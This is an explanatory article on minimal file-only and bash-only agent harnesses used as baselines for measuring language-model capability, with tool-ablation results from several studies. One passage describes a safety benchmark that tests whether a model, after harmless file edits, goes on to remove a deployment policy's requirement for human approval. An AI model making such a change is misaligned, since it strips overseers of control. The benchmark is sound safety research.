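# Minimal file-reading and file-writing agent harnesses as baselines: what they show about model capability

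## What a harness is and why researchers test models with a minimal one

A harness is the software around a language model that lets it work on a computer task. It gives the model instructions and tools, carries out the actions the model requests, returns the results and keeps a history of the attempt. Some researchers call it a scaffold. An AI agent that repairs software or searches a database is a model and a harness together, so a test of the agent measures both. Researchers who care mainly about the model therefore often use a very plain harness. Many give the model only a command line. The simplest harness offers just two tools, read_file and write_file, and no way to run a program. A model's score in such a harness is a baseline for comparison with other models or with more elaborate harnesses.

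### What the model does and what the harness adds

By itself, a language model only turns text into text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software first translates the input into tokens, which are integers that index entries in the model's vocabulary (usually a word or a piece of one). The model produces new tokens, and software translates those back into text. The model cannot open a file or check whether the code it has produced runs. It also keeps nothing from one call to the next, so any record of its earlier steps has to be in the text it receives. The context window, which is the maximum number of tokens the model can use in one call, limits the length of that text, and the tokens the model produces count towards the limit too.

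The harness runs a loop that lets the model work on a task over many calls. It sends the model the task, some general instructions and a description of each tool. If the model replies with an ordinary message, the loop ends. The reply may instead contain a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to do something, such as read a file. The harness then does it, adds the request and the result to the history, and sends the longer text back to the model. Researchers often call this a ReAct loop, because reasoning and action alternate in it. Bolin points out that a single job can involve hundreds of tool calls, and the history may then outgrow the context window. Some harnesses shorten the history at that point, while others stop. Most also have a stopping rule that does not depend on the model, such as a limit on steps, time or tokens.

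Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, write the whole arrangement as a pair, ⟨M, H⟩, for model and harness. They divide the harness into six responsibilities:

- what the model can observe
- what goes into its context
- how the loop runs
- which actions are available
- where files and records persist
- what checks and limits apply

Two harnesses can differ in any of these while the model stays exactly the same.

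Some of the differences are small features that catch the model's mistakes. Each time the model edits a Python file, the research harness built for *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks the file for syntax errors and undefined names and adds the findings to the result of the edit. It also blocks the model from overwriting a file it has not yet read, and inserts a reminder when the model repeats the same call over and over. A bare loop has none of these features, so the model has to notice such problems unaided.

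### How a benchmark turns attempts into a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks scored the same way. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with set inputs and criteria for success. In Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, each task is a folder containing an instruction, a self-contained computing environment and a test script, according to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench*. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues (mostly bug reports and requests for changes) from Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. The model has to change the project's code, and its solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others.

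The pass rate is the share of tasks solved, which SWE-bench lists as "% Resolved". It applies to one model in one harness with a fixed set of settings and limits. The SWE-bench team runs many models in its own small harness, mini-swe-agent. Its 1.x releases extracted the model's next action from its written reply and, where a model allowed it, set the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to zero. The 2.x releases use tool calls and don't set the temperature. The SWE-bench team warns that results from the two series are not necessarily comparable, even if the model, tasks and harness name are the same.

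The configuration also includes limits on how many tokens a model can use. In its own runs, described in *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI allows 2 million tokens of fresh input and output, and 20 million tokens of repeated input that the provider has cached. A model that passes either limit has to submit its work as it stands. With a higher limit, it could finish a repair that it would otherwise submit incomplete.

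### When a model fails, which part failed?

In a hypothetical task, a model must repair a program that reads dates incorrectly, using a harness that offers only read_file and write_file. The model finds the right function and writes a sound replacement, but misspells one variable. The tests crash and the task counts as failed. With a command line, the model could have run the program, seen the error message and corrected the spelling in the next step. It is therefore unclear whether to attribute the failure to the model or to the harness.

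The model did make the mistake, and a more careful model might have written the function correctly the first time. But programmers often misspell variables and find out by running the code, which the model could not do in this harness. The failure shows only that this model, without any way to test its work, did not complete this repair on this attempt. To learn more, a researcher has to give the same model a command line and repeat the task, preferably several times, since Anthropic notes that a model's output varies between attempts. If the model then reads the error message and still cannot repair the program, the missing tool becomes a much weaker explanation for the failure.

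A published pass rate summarises hundreds of such cases in one number. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, list the harness decisions that affect it: how to assemble the text for the model, how to interpret its replies, when to retry, what to summarise and when to stop. Yet the number usually appears beside the model's name alone, and readers take it as a property of the model, a sign of progress on the benchmark, or the performance of the complete agent. Zhang and colleagues hold that only the last reading is well defined, because the other two require separating the model from the harness, which current reporting does not do. A minimal harness is small enough to describe, though using one does not provide that separation.

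### Reasons for keeping the harness minimal

The SWE-bench team has published the clearest rationale for testing models with a minimal harness. Its original leaderboard accepts any system that can resolve GitHub issues, from simple loops to systems that retrieve documents first or that make several attempts and review them. The team calls all of these valid solutions, but says it was mainly interested at the start in evaluating language models. Models are hard to compare in a table where both the model and the surrounding system change from row to row, so the team introduced a "Bash Only" leaderboard to make an "apples-to-apples comparison" easier. Every model on it runs in mini-swe-agent with one tool, bash, a command-line shell through which it can read, write and search files and run programs. This leaderboard is now the default view of SWE-bench Verified on the SWE-bench site. Vals AI,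 an independent testing company, chose a minimal bash-only harness for the same purpose.

The team also states that it does not tune the setup to reach higher scores. It only makes general repairs and clarifies the prompt. This matters because a developer who improves a harness by studying one model's failures will tend to produce a harness that suits that model, and it then no longer provides a common standard for comparing models.

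The agents that AI companies sell are hard to use as a common interface for testing models. Terminal-Bench's *Terminus* (2025) explains why the benchmark's developers wrote their own harness instead of relying on products such as Claude Code or Codex. Claude Code worked only with models from its maker, Anthropic, and other companies may also have designed their agents around their own models' strengths and limitations. Some products stop to ask a person for approval, which doesn't work in an unattended test. The products also run inside the test environment, where a broken network connection can disable the agent before the model has done anything. Terminus runs outside the environment and gives the model one tool, a terminal session that it controls by sending keystrokes.

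Test results can also reflect the knowledge of the people who built the harness. Production harnesses, the ones built for everyday use, contain a good deal of human experience of how to get work done. According to Bolin, Codex ships with instructions written for particular models and a tool for keeping a plan. In a bare loop, the model has to supply more of the method. According to mini-swe-agent's project page, *Nano SWE Agent*, the developers put great emphasis on special tools in 2024 but later concluded that more capable models no longer needed many of them. They advise telling the model to work out unusual operations in the shell. The approach also adapts well to other fields. *You don't need long context* (2026) used mini-swe-agent for programming and terminal tasks and generalised it for the rest, keeping the loop and bash interface but changing the instructions, the environments and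 the rules for submitting an answer. People still make those choices, so even a minimal harness has a little built-in task knowledge.

A more practical reason to use a minimal harness is that it takes less work to build and set up. The core of mini-swe-agent is about 100 lines of Python. It needs only bash inside the test environment, and it runs each command as an independent process, which makes it easy to run many tasks at once. Running the model can still be expensive, because a simple loop that never trims its history sends all of it with every call. Epoch AI observes that token use therefore grows quadratically with the number of calls.

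Plain harnesses are also easier to inspect. Since mini-swe-agent only adds to its history, the saved record of a run is the same text that the model received, and a researcher diagnosing a failure does not have to reconstruct what a hidden component removed or rewrote. *Open Security Benchmark* (2026), whose harness gives agents two tools for querying a security database, makes it a design rule that the recorded run alone must be enough to observe and reproduce every action. Each task gets a private, disposable copy of the data, so one attempt cannot alter the conditions of the next. A researcher can therefore reproduce the recorded sequence of actions, though a new run of the same model may well choose different ones.

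Even a minimal harness may not be neutral. Terminal-Bench describes Terminus as intentionally simple so that it does not favour one model over another, and simplicity removes the most obvious kind of tailoring. But a bash-only harness is closer to the training of a model that has done much shell work than to that of a model that learned with dedicated editing tools. Zhang and colleagues accept a single fixed harness as a valid way to compare models, but note that any such harness contains design choices that interact with the models under test. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) similarly objects that many leaderboards hold either the harness or the model fixed, and so never measure how the two combine.

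### Three uses of a baseline

How much these doubts matter depends on what the baseline is for. The SWE-bench team wants to compare models, so it tests them all in the same harness, which ideally should not suit one model much better than another. The team does not need to find the highest score each model could reach.

Harness developers instead hold the model constant and ask what a better harness adds. *Harness-Bench* (2026) takes a buyer's perspective, examining what different harnesses enable the same model to deliver and at what cost. Fan and colleagues study individual components. They keep the loop fixed and vary planning, the set of tools and the handling of history, because comparing two complete harnesses cannot show which component made the difference. Developers use the minimal harness as a starting point and hope to remove its weaknesses.

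Safety evaluators often want to estimate the most a model can do. The British government's AI Security Institute works on elicitation, the search for prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's abilities. The institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* warns that without such techniques, evaluators may badly underestimate what a skilled or malicious user could get from the model. The institute's methods include giving the model access to a command line, generating several candidate answers and choosing among them, and using more elaborate harnesses. Its checklist also calls for an appropriate baseline, but only as the starting point for the search. A low score in a minimal harness is weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill, since a determined user would try other harnesses.

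*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, begins with defining the evaluation's objective and choosing a benchmark. It acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective. A hypothetical example shows why it matters to define the objective first. Suppose model A solves 40 of 100 tasks with only read_file and write_file, and model B solves 30. If repeated tests confirm the margin, a researcher can conclude that A works better through that interface. Now both models get a command line, and A rises to 55 while B rises to 70. The first scores are still a correct comparison under the original conditions, and the harness developer can use them as baselines to measure the gains of 15 and 40 percentage points. But an evaluator who took 30 as B's limit would have missed more than half of the tasks B can solve with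 a command line.

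## How an agent with only read_file and write_file works

A file-only harness needs very little code. *Your First Harness*, a tutorial for programmers, prints a complete one in about 50 lines of Python. Its loop comes down to this:

```
history = [general instructions, task]
repeat at most 15 times:
    reply = model(history, tool descriptions)
    add reply to history
    if reply contains no tool call:
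        stop and return reply
    for each tool call in reply:
        result = output of the tool, or the text of the error
        add result to history
stop and return "Max turns reached."
```

The only information the model receives about the tools in advance is a description of each tool's name, purpose and arguments. It never receives the Python code that opens and saves the files. One reply can contain several tool calls, so the limit of 15 applies to replies, not file operations.

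If the model writes that it will correct a function but doesn't call write_file, the harness treats that message as the final answer and the file stays unchanged. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) studied document editing with a slightly larger harness that guards against this. The model has to call a separate tool, finish, when it is done, and the harness rejects that call if the model has not yet changed anything. If the model stops making tool calls without having written anything, the harness sends it a reminder. Each run is limited to 25 turns and 500,000 tokens.

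The tutorial's harness returns most errors to the model as text. If the model requests a file that doesn't exist, the harness adds an error message to the history, and the model can try another path in its next reply. But the harness decodes a tool call's arguments before its error handling begins, so a garbled or incomplete call crashes the program. Long files make such calls more likely (see the arithmetic below).

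### What the two tools do

Tools named read_file and write_file can work in quite different ways. The table compares the tutorial's versions with the more carefully designed ones in Fan and colleagues' research harness, which also has tools for searching, editing and running commands.

| | *Your First Harness* | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments of read_file | path | path, first line, number of lines |
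| What read_file returns | the plain text of the file | numbered lines and a header stating the range |
| Long files | returns everything | returns 2,000 lines unless the model asks for more; refuses files above a set size |
| Read errors | Python's error message | a message for a missing file, a folder, a binary file or a starting line past the end |
| Arguments of write_file | path, content | path, content, overwrite |
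| If the file already exists | replaces it without warning | replaces it only if overwrite is true and the model has read the whole file |
| If the folder is missing | creates it | creates it |
| What write_file returns | the number of characters written | a comparison of the old and new text |
| Paths outside the project | allows them | rejects them |

These details can decide whether a task succeeds. Suppose a harness combines the 2,000-line default for reading with the tutorial's unguarded writing, and the model has to correct a file of 2,500 lines. If the model reads the file once and writes back only what it received, the last 500 lines are lost, and the harness still reports a successful write. Fan and colleagues' version would reject that write because it requires the model to read the full file first.

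If read_file returns everything, one very long file can fill the context window. Fan and colleagues prevent this with a size limit, and their error message includes advice to use the shell to look at part of the file. With the same limit, an agent that has only read_file and write_file could not read any of the file, because it has no shell.

### A small repair, step by step

Take a hypothetical task: the function `median` in `stats.py` gives wrong answers for lists with an even number of items, and the model has to fix it. The harness sends the general instructions, the task and the two tool descriptions. The model replies with a call to read_file for `stats.py`, and the harness adds the contents to the history:

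```python
def median(values):
    ordered = sorted(values)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

For the list 1, 2, 3, 4 this code returns 3, though the median is 2.5. The model works this out from the text alone. Its second reply is a call to write_file with the path and the complete new contents:

```python
def median(values):
    ordered = sorted(values)
    middle = len(ordered) // 2
    if len(ordered) % 2 == 1:
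        return ordered[middle]
    return (ordered[middle - 1] + ordered[middle]) / 2
```

The harness replaces the file and returns the number of characters written. The model's third reply describes the change and contains no tool call, so the loop ends. The model could have read the file again first, but that would only have confirmed that the harness saved the text.

The new function calculates medians correctly. But suppose another file, `report.py`, uses the median of some row numbers to pick a row from a list. The old function always returned one of the row numbers. For an even number of rows, the new one returns the result of a division, which in Python is a decimal number even when its value is whole (2.0, for example). Python doesn't accept a decimal number as a position in a list, so the report now crashes. If the benchmark has a test for the report, that test passed before the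 repair and fails after it, so the task counts as failed.

A model with a shell could have searched the project for "median", found `report.py` and run the existing tests. The crash would have produced an error message with the file and line number. The file-only model can't list a folder or search the contents of files, and reading `stats.py` wouldn't lead it to `report.py`, because `stats.py` doesn't mention the file that uses it. It could write a new test file but can't run any code, so the only error messages it receives are about reading and writing files.

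Without a search tool, the model can still find some files by trying conventional names such as `README.md` or following the import lines in a file it has already read. It can also learn a little from failed guesses. On most systems the tutorial's read_file returns one error for a path that doesn't exist and another for a folder, so the model can find out that a folder named `tests` exists, but not what is in it. Each guess adds to the history and may use up a turn.

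In the tutorial's demonstration, a user asks the agent to write a haiku in `hello.txt` and then asks it to read the file back, which it does. But the printed code starts a new history for every request, so on the second request the model would not have the file name or any other record of the first. It would have to guess the path or ask the user.

Fan and colleagues label each turn of a bug-fixing run by its main purpose: locating the relevant code, reproducing the fault, fixing it, verifying the fix, or other work such as installing packages. In a file-only harness, the model can still fix code, but it can locate code only by reading paths it knows or guesses. It cannot reproduce the fault or run tests, however good its reasoning is.

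### What it costs to rewrite a whole file

write_file can't change part of a file. To alter one line, the model has to produce every other line again. For a file of 2,000 lines with about 10 tokens a line, the output is

2,000 × 10 = 20,000 tokens.

Model providers and researchers usually cap the tokens in one reply. Under a cap of 16,384 tokens, the reply breaks off after about 1,640 lines, in the middle of the tool call. The tutorial's harness would then crash, because it can't decode half a call. A harness that handled this failure would return an error, but the model would hit the same cap on the next try. Writing the file in two halves fails too, because the second write replaces the first. If the file is program code, the model could split it into several new files and leave a short one that imports them. That would reorganise someone's project only to get around a limit of the harness,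 and the model would still have to write out all 20,000 tokens.

The longest file a model can rewrite depends on the cap. The tutorial's variant for Anthropic's Claude models allows 4,096 tokens per reply, or about 400 lines. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a benchmark with a cap of 30,000 tokens, or about 3,000 lines. Both line counts are slightly too high because the path and the formatting of the call also use tokens, and they may be much too high if the model's reasoning counts towards the cap.

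A replace-text tool avoids nearly all of this rewriting. *datasette-agent-edit 0.1a0* (Willison, 2026) describes the one in the Claude text editor. The model supplies an exact piece of the old text and its replacement, and the tool makes the change only if the old text occurs exactly once in the file. For a one-line change, the path, the old line, the new line and a little context come to perhaps 100 tokens, compared with 20,000 for the full rewrite. Three successive one-line changes take about 300 tokens with this tool and 60,000 with write_file.

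Rewriting a 2,000-line file to change one line also puts the other 1,999 lines at risk. If the model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of accidentally altering each line, and the errors were independent, it would copy all 1,999 lines correctly about 82% of the time (0.9999^1,999). Nearly one rewrite in five would contain an unintended change. This error rate is only an illustration, and real errors seem to be less evenly spread.

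Laban and colleagues measured how documents deteriorate when models rewrite them repeatedly. They had models make an edit and then reverse it, such as splitting an account book into separate files by type of expense and merging them again, and compared the result with the original. In the main tests the model had no tools and wrote out each revised document in full. With GPT 5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, the average similarity after 20 edits was 91.4% for documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% for documents of about 10,000. These edits were far more demanding than changing one line, so the losses include errors of judgement as well as copying errors. Across the 19 models in the main experiment, most of the damage came from a few steps that each lowered a document's score by at least 10 points, while many other steps left the document almost intact. A short test of whole-file writing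 can therefore miss the problem.

### Which tasks suit two file tools

Two file tools are enough when the model knows which files matter, the files are short and the task only requires text, such as drafting a policy, translating subtitles or correcting a date in a configuration file. A shell would add little to such work, so a poor result is fairly good evidence of a weakness in the model's reading, judgement or writing.

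Other tasks are possible but laborious. To rename a function that appears in 40 files, the model needs all 40 paths and must read and rewrite every file. To move a file, it must copy the text to a new path, and it can only overwrite the original with nothing, not delete it. Laban and colleagues gave their models a delete_file tool. A low score on tasks like these may reflect limits on turns and output as much as a lack of skill.

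An agent with only read_file and write_file can't do tasks that require it to observe a running program. It can't measure which part of a program is slow, check that a server starts, or train a statistical model and report its accuracy. It could write down a plausible number, but the number would be made up.

On programming tasks, a file-only agent's chances depend largely on who runs the code. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) distinguishes benchmarks that ask for changes to existing code, such as SWE-bench, from those that grade the numerical output of code the agent has written. In the first kind, the benchmark runs the tests after the agent has finished, so a file-only agent can sometimes succeed with an untested repair. In the second kind, it cannot succeed if it must submit the output itself, but it may if the benchmark accepts a program and runs it.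 Even then, the rules can prevent it from submitting. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, the simpler of the two agents may submit only if its latest run of the code finished without an error, so a file-only agent could not submit even a correct program.

### Most minimal harnesses include a shell

Researchers usually mean something more powerful than a file-only harness when they call a harness minimal. The best-known example is mini-swe-agent, the SWE-bench team's small bash-only harness. It runs each command independently, so if a model changes to another folder in one command, the next command still starts in the original folder. According to *You don't need long context*, the model receives each command's output, a code that indicates success or failure, and any execution error. The file-only model lacked the last two when repairing `median`.

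*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven harnesses and treats mini-swe-agent as the lower end of the range. Its only safety controls, for example, are limits on cost and steps. The paper places Pi, another of the eleven, in a countertrend towards small cores. Pi keeps its central program small and lets users add almost everything else as extensions. The word "minimal" describes how Pi's developers organise the software, and readers can infer little from it about what an agent can do with extensions. Anyone using Pi as a benchmark baseline would therefore have to state which extensions were active.

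Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Lita*, wanted to remove guidance that might hide a model's weaknesses, such as instructions for solving a particular benchmark. Their harness, Lita, still has an editor, a terminal, a search tool and a tool for ending the task. It also has think and plan tools, which let the model write down its reasoning and next steps. Lita keeps the full history by default, but the model can be allowed to summarise it. A stripped-down version, Lita-mini, has only the terminal.

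Dai and colleagues also propose a measure of how light a harness is, which combines the number of tools with the number of tokens in the instructions, opening prompt and tool descriptions. Counting tools makes sense for comparing the effort that went into two designs, but it is a poor guide to what an agent can do. By that count, a file-only harness, with two tools, is more complex than mini-swe-agent, whose only tool is a shell. But a shell can do everything the two file tools do, since `cat` prints a file and redirecting output to a path writes one. It can also search a project with `grep`, change a single line with `sed` and run the tests.

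Good results in a bash-only harness do not show that a file-only harness would work as well, because bash also lets the model search the project and run its code. The *mini-swe-agent* project page reports that Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, solved 74% of SWE-bench Verified in its bash-only harness. This supports the view that a capable model needs few special tools once it has a shell, but it does not show how many of the same tasks the model would have solved by only reading and writing files.

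The same caution applies to other simple designs. The baseline in *SWE-Edit* (2026), which follows a reference design from Anthropic, also has two tools, but they are a shell and an editor that replaces text. Barbaste and colleagues end their study with a 90-line harness for readers to copy, which includes bash and tools for reading, writing and replacing text. In *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (2026), the "basic" agent can run shell commands and Python. It is also told when its submission has the wrong structure and can correct it.

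### Benchmarks rarely use file-only baselines

Very few benchmark papers use a harness with only file tools, so good published measurements of what models can do in one are scarce. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* points out that the successors to SWE-bench vary the difficulty, programming language and form of the tasks, but never the agent's tools. Its own experiment restricts agents to a tool that executes code, which is the opposite of a file-only test.

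The clearest example comes from safety research. In *Boiling the Frog*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026) test whether a model that has made a series of harmless edits to office files will go on to make a dangerous one, such as removing the requirement for human approval from a deployment policy. Their harness provides list_dir, read_file and write_file, confines all three to one folder, blocks network access and gives the model a short record of its earlier tool calls. The researchers call the tool set "deliberately minimal" and explain that browsers, shells and databases would add realism but also more sources of variation. File tools suit their question because the dangerous outcome is a change to a file. However, the benchmark's main score measures whether a model makes unsafe changes, so it does not show how many programming tasks the model could solve with the same tools. Including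 list_dir also removes one of the worst handicaps of a strict two-tool harness, which is that the model cannot discover paths.

*InfoOrgBench* (2026) tests whether agents can arrange scattered records into a sensible hierarchy. Its simple agent has no shell, but it resembles a file-only agent less closely because it has tools to list, read, search and move records and check the inventory. A file-only agent would have to search and move records by reading and rewriting files.

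In a follow-up experiment, Laban and colleagues gave four OpenAI models tools, including read_file, run_python and a write_file that always replaces the whole file, and found that the tools didn't improve the results. This wasn't a file-only test, because a model with run_python can replace one line by running a short script, and it can check the result. In the Hacker News thread *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, the software developer Simon Willison objected that reading and writing whole files was "just round-tripping with an extra step". He argued that the results reflected the design of the harness more than the models, though he also noted that the models had run_python. In Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, the same team concedes that the simplified harness does not represent production systems built for particular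 kinds of work.

The models often wrote files directly instead of running code with run_python. GPT 5.4 made its edits with code alone in 45% of cases, with direct writing alone in 49%, and with both in 6%. The older GPT 4.1 used code alone in only 10% of cases and direct writing alone in 75%. Laban and colleagues allowed either method in their instructions and left out tasks that a short script could complete. Their experiment therefore shows what these models did when they had a choice. Testing what the models could do with file tools alone would require removing run_python and repeating the runs.

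## How missing tools change the score

A missing tool can lower a score in several ways. The model may have no other way to perform an action, or only a slower one that uses up its steps and tokens. It may lose feedback about its errors. It may also keep calling a tool it learned to use in training, even though the harness doesn't have it. To measure the total loss, researchers usually run an ablation, in which they remove a tool, change nothing else and compare the scores. Ablations published in 2026 found large losses for some models and tasks, almost none for others, and gains in a few cases.

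### Tools also show the model its environment

Some actions, such as timing a program, have no substitute in a file-only harness. But many tools also show the model part of its environment, so removing one takes away information as well as an action.

*What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of losing a tool's help from the effect of losing the information it provides. The study used an agent that answers questions by writing database queries in the language SQL. One of its tools turned a structured request into SQL, and that SQL was the only place where the agent could see the real names of tables and columns. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 197 tasks, removing the tool lowered the success rate by 6.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. When a lookup that returned the names but wrote no SQL replaced the tool, the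 success rate was 24.9 points higher than with no replacement and 18.3 points higher than with the original tool. The small drop had therefore combined a large loss from removing the names with a large gain from removing the help in writing SQL.

The loss also depended on how well the model could guess the names. On a second set of databases, Gemini succeeded on 76.8% of tasks without the tool, because the real names resembled the descriptions it could still read. When the researchers replaced the names with meaningless codes, its success rate fell to 22.2%.

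A file-only agent can't list directories, so it has to know or guess file paths. It may remember the layout of a well-known open-source project from training, but not that of a private one. Including the file paths in the prompt would fix the failures caused by not knowing them, without adding a tool.

### Slower routes and unseen errors

Extra steps lower a score only if the run reaches a limit or the model makes a mistake along the way. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) gives an example from phone tasks. With only bash, Codex took ten steps to recover from a quoting error caused by a single apostrophe in a note. With a file-writing tool as well, it saved the note in one call. Both runs succeeded. In another task, similar errors kept the bash-only agent from reading a database, and it failed the task.

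Strong models can usually do programming work about as well without file tools if they can run code. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* tested Claude Code (with Sonnet 4.6) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) with their normal tools, with a shell but no editing tools, and with a single tool that runs code. Pass rates differed by less than three percentage points. On SWE-bench tasks, Claude Code produced about 40% more output tokens with the single tool, probably in part because it had to write a script for every edit. Codex became about 20% cheaper. Specialised tools seem to have mattered much more in 2024, when they raised the score of SWE-agent, an early research harness, by 10.7 points compared with a plain shell.

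Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, tested the opposite case, in which agents lose code execution. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 100 from SWE-bench Lite, another selection of GitHub issues. In one condition, the agents could run anything. In the other, the researchers told them in the prompt not to run tests and did not install the projects' dependencies.

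| Agent and model | Tasks | Solved without execution | Solved with execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | Lite | 63% | 64% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | 64% | 67% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Lite | 74% | 73% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Verified | 73% | 75% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Claude Code sometimes ignored the instruction, so its Verified runs were repeated with test commands blocked in the software, and it solved 63% of the tasks. With 100 tasks per comparison, these results rule out a collapse in the score but not a real loss of several points.

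This is surprising, because programmers rely heavily on test results. Lin and colleagues found two reasons. First, the agents finished 54–66% of the tasks with a single edit, whether or not they could run code. Second, when agents could run code and still failed, their repair had usually passed the tests they chose to run (81–100% of failures), which gave them false confidence, and then failed the benchmark's own tests. However, the agents in both conditions could still search the project and edit parts of files, so this experiment removed much less than a file-only harness does.

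### One harness with parts switched on and off

Fan and colleagues tested how the same change in tools affects different models. They used three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3, with 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters, and Mistral-Medium-3.5, which has 128 billion. Each model attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and all 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.1, with at most 300 steps per task.

The full tool set had bash and separate tools for reading, writing and editing files, listing folders, finding files by name, searching file contents and fetching web pages. The bash-only version kept only bash and two auxiliary tools, one for planning and one for recalling earlier results. The loop, planning instructions and history handling stayed the same. The table gives pass rates, and asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

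| Model | SWE-bench, full tools | SWE-bench, bash only | Terminal-Bench, full tools | Terminal-Bench, bash only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2%* | 13.5% | 3.4%* |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | 28.1% | 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4%* | 44.9% | 50.6% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4%* | 37.1% | 43.8% |

The 30B model failed mostly by calling tools that the harness did not provide. It made tool calls it had learned in training instead of doing the same operations with shell commands. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of the bash-only runs ended after such calls, and the average run fell from 71 turns to 15. Many of these runs ended before the model had seriously attempted the task, so the 3.4% score is a poor measure of its programming skill.

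Mistral-Medium-3.5 had a different problem on SWE-bench. With only bash, it ended 164 runs (32.8%) without editing any file, compared with 6 (1.2%) with the full tools. It also solved 116 fewer tasks, 227 instead of 343. If it would otherwise have solved the 158 extra tasks it left unedited at its full-tools rate of 68.6%, they account for about 108 of the 116. This estimate is rough because the abandoned tasks may have been harder than average, but most of the loss could plausibly come from runs in which the model never attempted a repair.

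On Terminal-Bench, Mistral's result reversed, and it solved six more of the 89 tasks with bash alone than with every tool. That gain is too small to rule out chance. Fan and colleagues argue that removing the other tools disrupted Mistral's usual way of working less than it did on SWE-bench. When it had every tool, Mistral already used bash for 71.9% of its actions in the project folder on Terminal-Bench, but for only 40.4% on SWE-bench.

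The 120B model lost little accuracy but took longer. Its average run grew from 77 turns to 101 on SWE-bench and from 70 to 96 on Terminal-Bench. The 300-step limit usually left room for the extra turns, but a tighter one might have caused failures. The 550B model worked faster with bash alone. It made larger edits and 32% fewer tool calls on SWE-bench, and its average cost per task fell from $2.33 to $1.11.

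Fan and colleagues also removed the harness's planning feature, a tool for writing and updating a task plan together with reminders to use it, but kept the other tools. Without planning, the score of the weakest model, the 30B, fell from 25.2% to 13.6% on SWE-bench. Its median run shortened from 40 turns to 5, and the share of runs that ended without an edit rose from 27.8% to 68.6%. The stronger 550B model and Mistral scored slightly higher on SWE-bench without planning (by 2.0 and 0.4 points), but their costs rose by more than 40%, mainly because they kept checking repairs they had already made.

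Removing the file tools in these comparisons also removed their built-in safeguards against blind overwriting and faulty edits, and the general instructions changed too. Instructions alone can have a large effect. In *It's Not the Capability*, Cho (2026) used 24 small tasks for which the prompt contained every file and the model had no tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 95.8% with a two-line prompt and 58.3% when the prompt also set out a four-step procedure and a list of permitted files. Cho ran each task only once per condition, as did Fan and colleagues. The largest differences in Fan and colleagues' experiment are probably real, but they reflect changes to the whole interface, with Bash present in both versions, and can't show how much any single tool contributed.

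### Strong models without a shell

*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested two frontier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with and without a shell. One of the benchmarks it used, TheAgentCompany, simulates a software company with internal web services, shared files and coworkers played by a language model. For its 174 tasks, the Microsoft-led team wrote 60 specialised tools, six of which handled files, and compared agents that had only these tools with agents that had only bash.

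Opus 4.8 scored 44.9% with the catalogue and 69.4% with bash, while GPT-5.5 scored 45.3% and 67.1%. These scores include partial credit. The share of tasks the models solved completely roughly doubled with bash. On APEX-Agents, which has 480 tasks from banking, consulting and law, bash had a smaller advantage of 7.4 points for Opus 4.8 and 4.8 points for GPT-5.5. Agents with both bash and the specialised tools did no better than those with bash alone.

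Part of the difference comes from the catalogue agents taking longer to do the same work. On TheAgentCompany, 16.2% of their calls exactly repeated an earlier call, compared with 0.3% of the bash agents' calls, perhaps because one shell command can contain a loop. Opus 4.8 used about 945,000 tokens per task with the catalogue and 264,000 with bash.

Mak and colleagues tested whether combining calls would close the gap by letting the models write programs that could only call the catalogue's tools. Opus 4.8 rose to 52.9%, about a third of the way to its bash score, and GPT-5.5 stayed at 45.1%. The test is imperfect because more than a third of these program calls failed, but it suggests that bash also allowed useful actions that the catalogue did not cover. A better catalogue might have covered some of them.

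*Testing if "bash is all you need"* (Goyal, 2026) compares file tools with a shell more directly. Agents answered questions about a collection of GitHub issues and pull requests. One agent queried a database in SQL, one had a shell, and one could only search and read files. Both organisations behind the test are vendors. Goyal's company, Braintrust, sells evaluation software, and Vercel makes just-bash, the shell used in the test.

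| Agent | Accuracy | Average tokens | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 100% | 155,531 | $0.51 | 45 s |
| Shell | 52.7% | 1,062,031 | $3.34 | 401 s |
| File search and reading | 63.0% | 1,275,871 | $3.89 | 126 s |

The original scores, 63.0% for the file tools and 52.7% for the shell, do not justify ranking file tools above a shell, because they date from before the two companies checked the results. Simple commands in just-bash had been timing out after ten seconds because there were 68,000 files to examine, and the shell agent did not know how the data files were organised. Five questions had wrong or ambiguous reference answers, and a loading error had shifted some of the data. After the repairs, Goyal writes, the gap "narrowed considerably".

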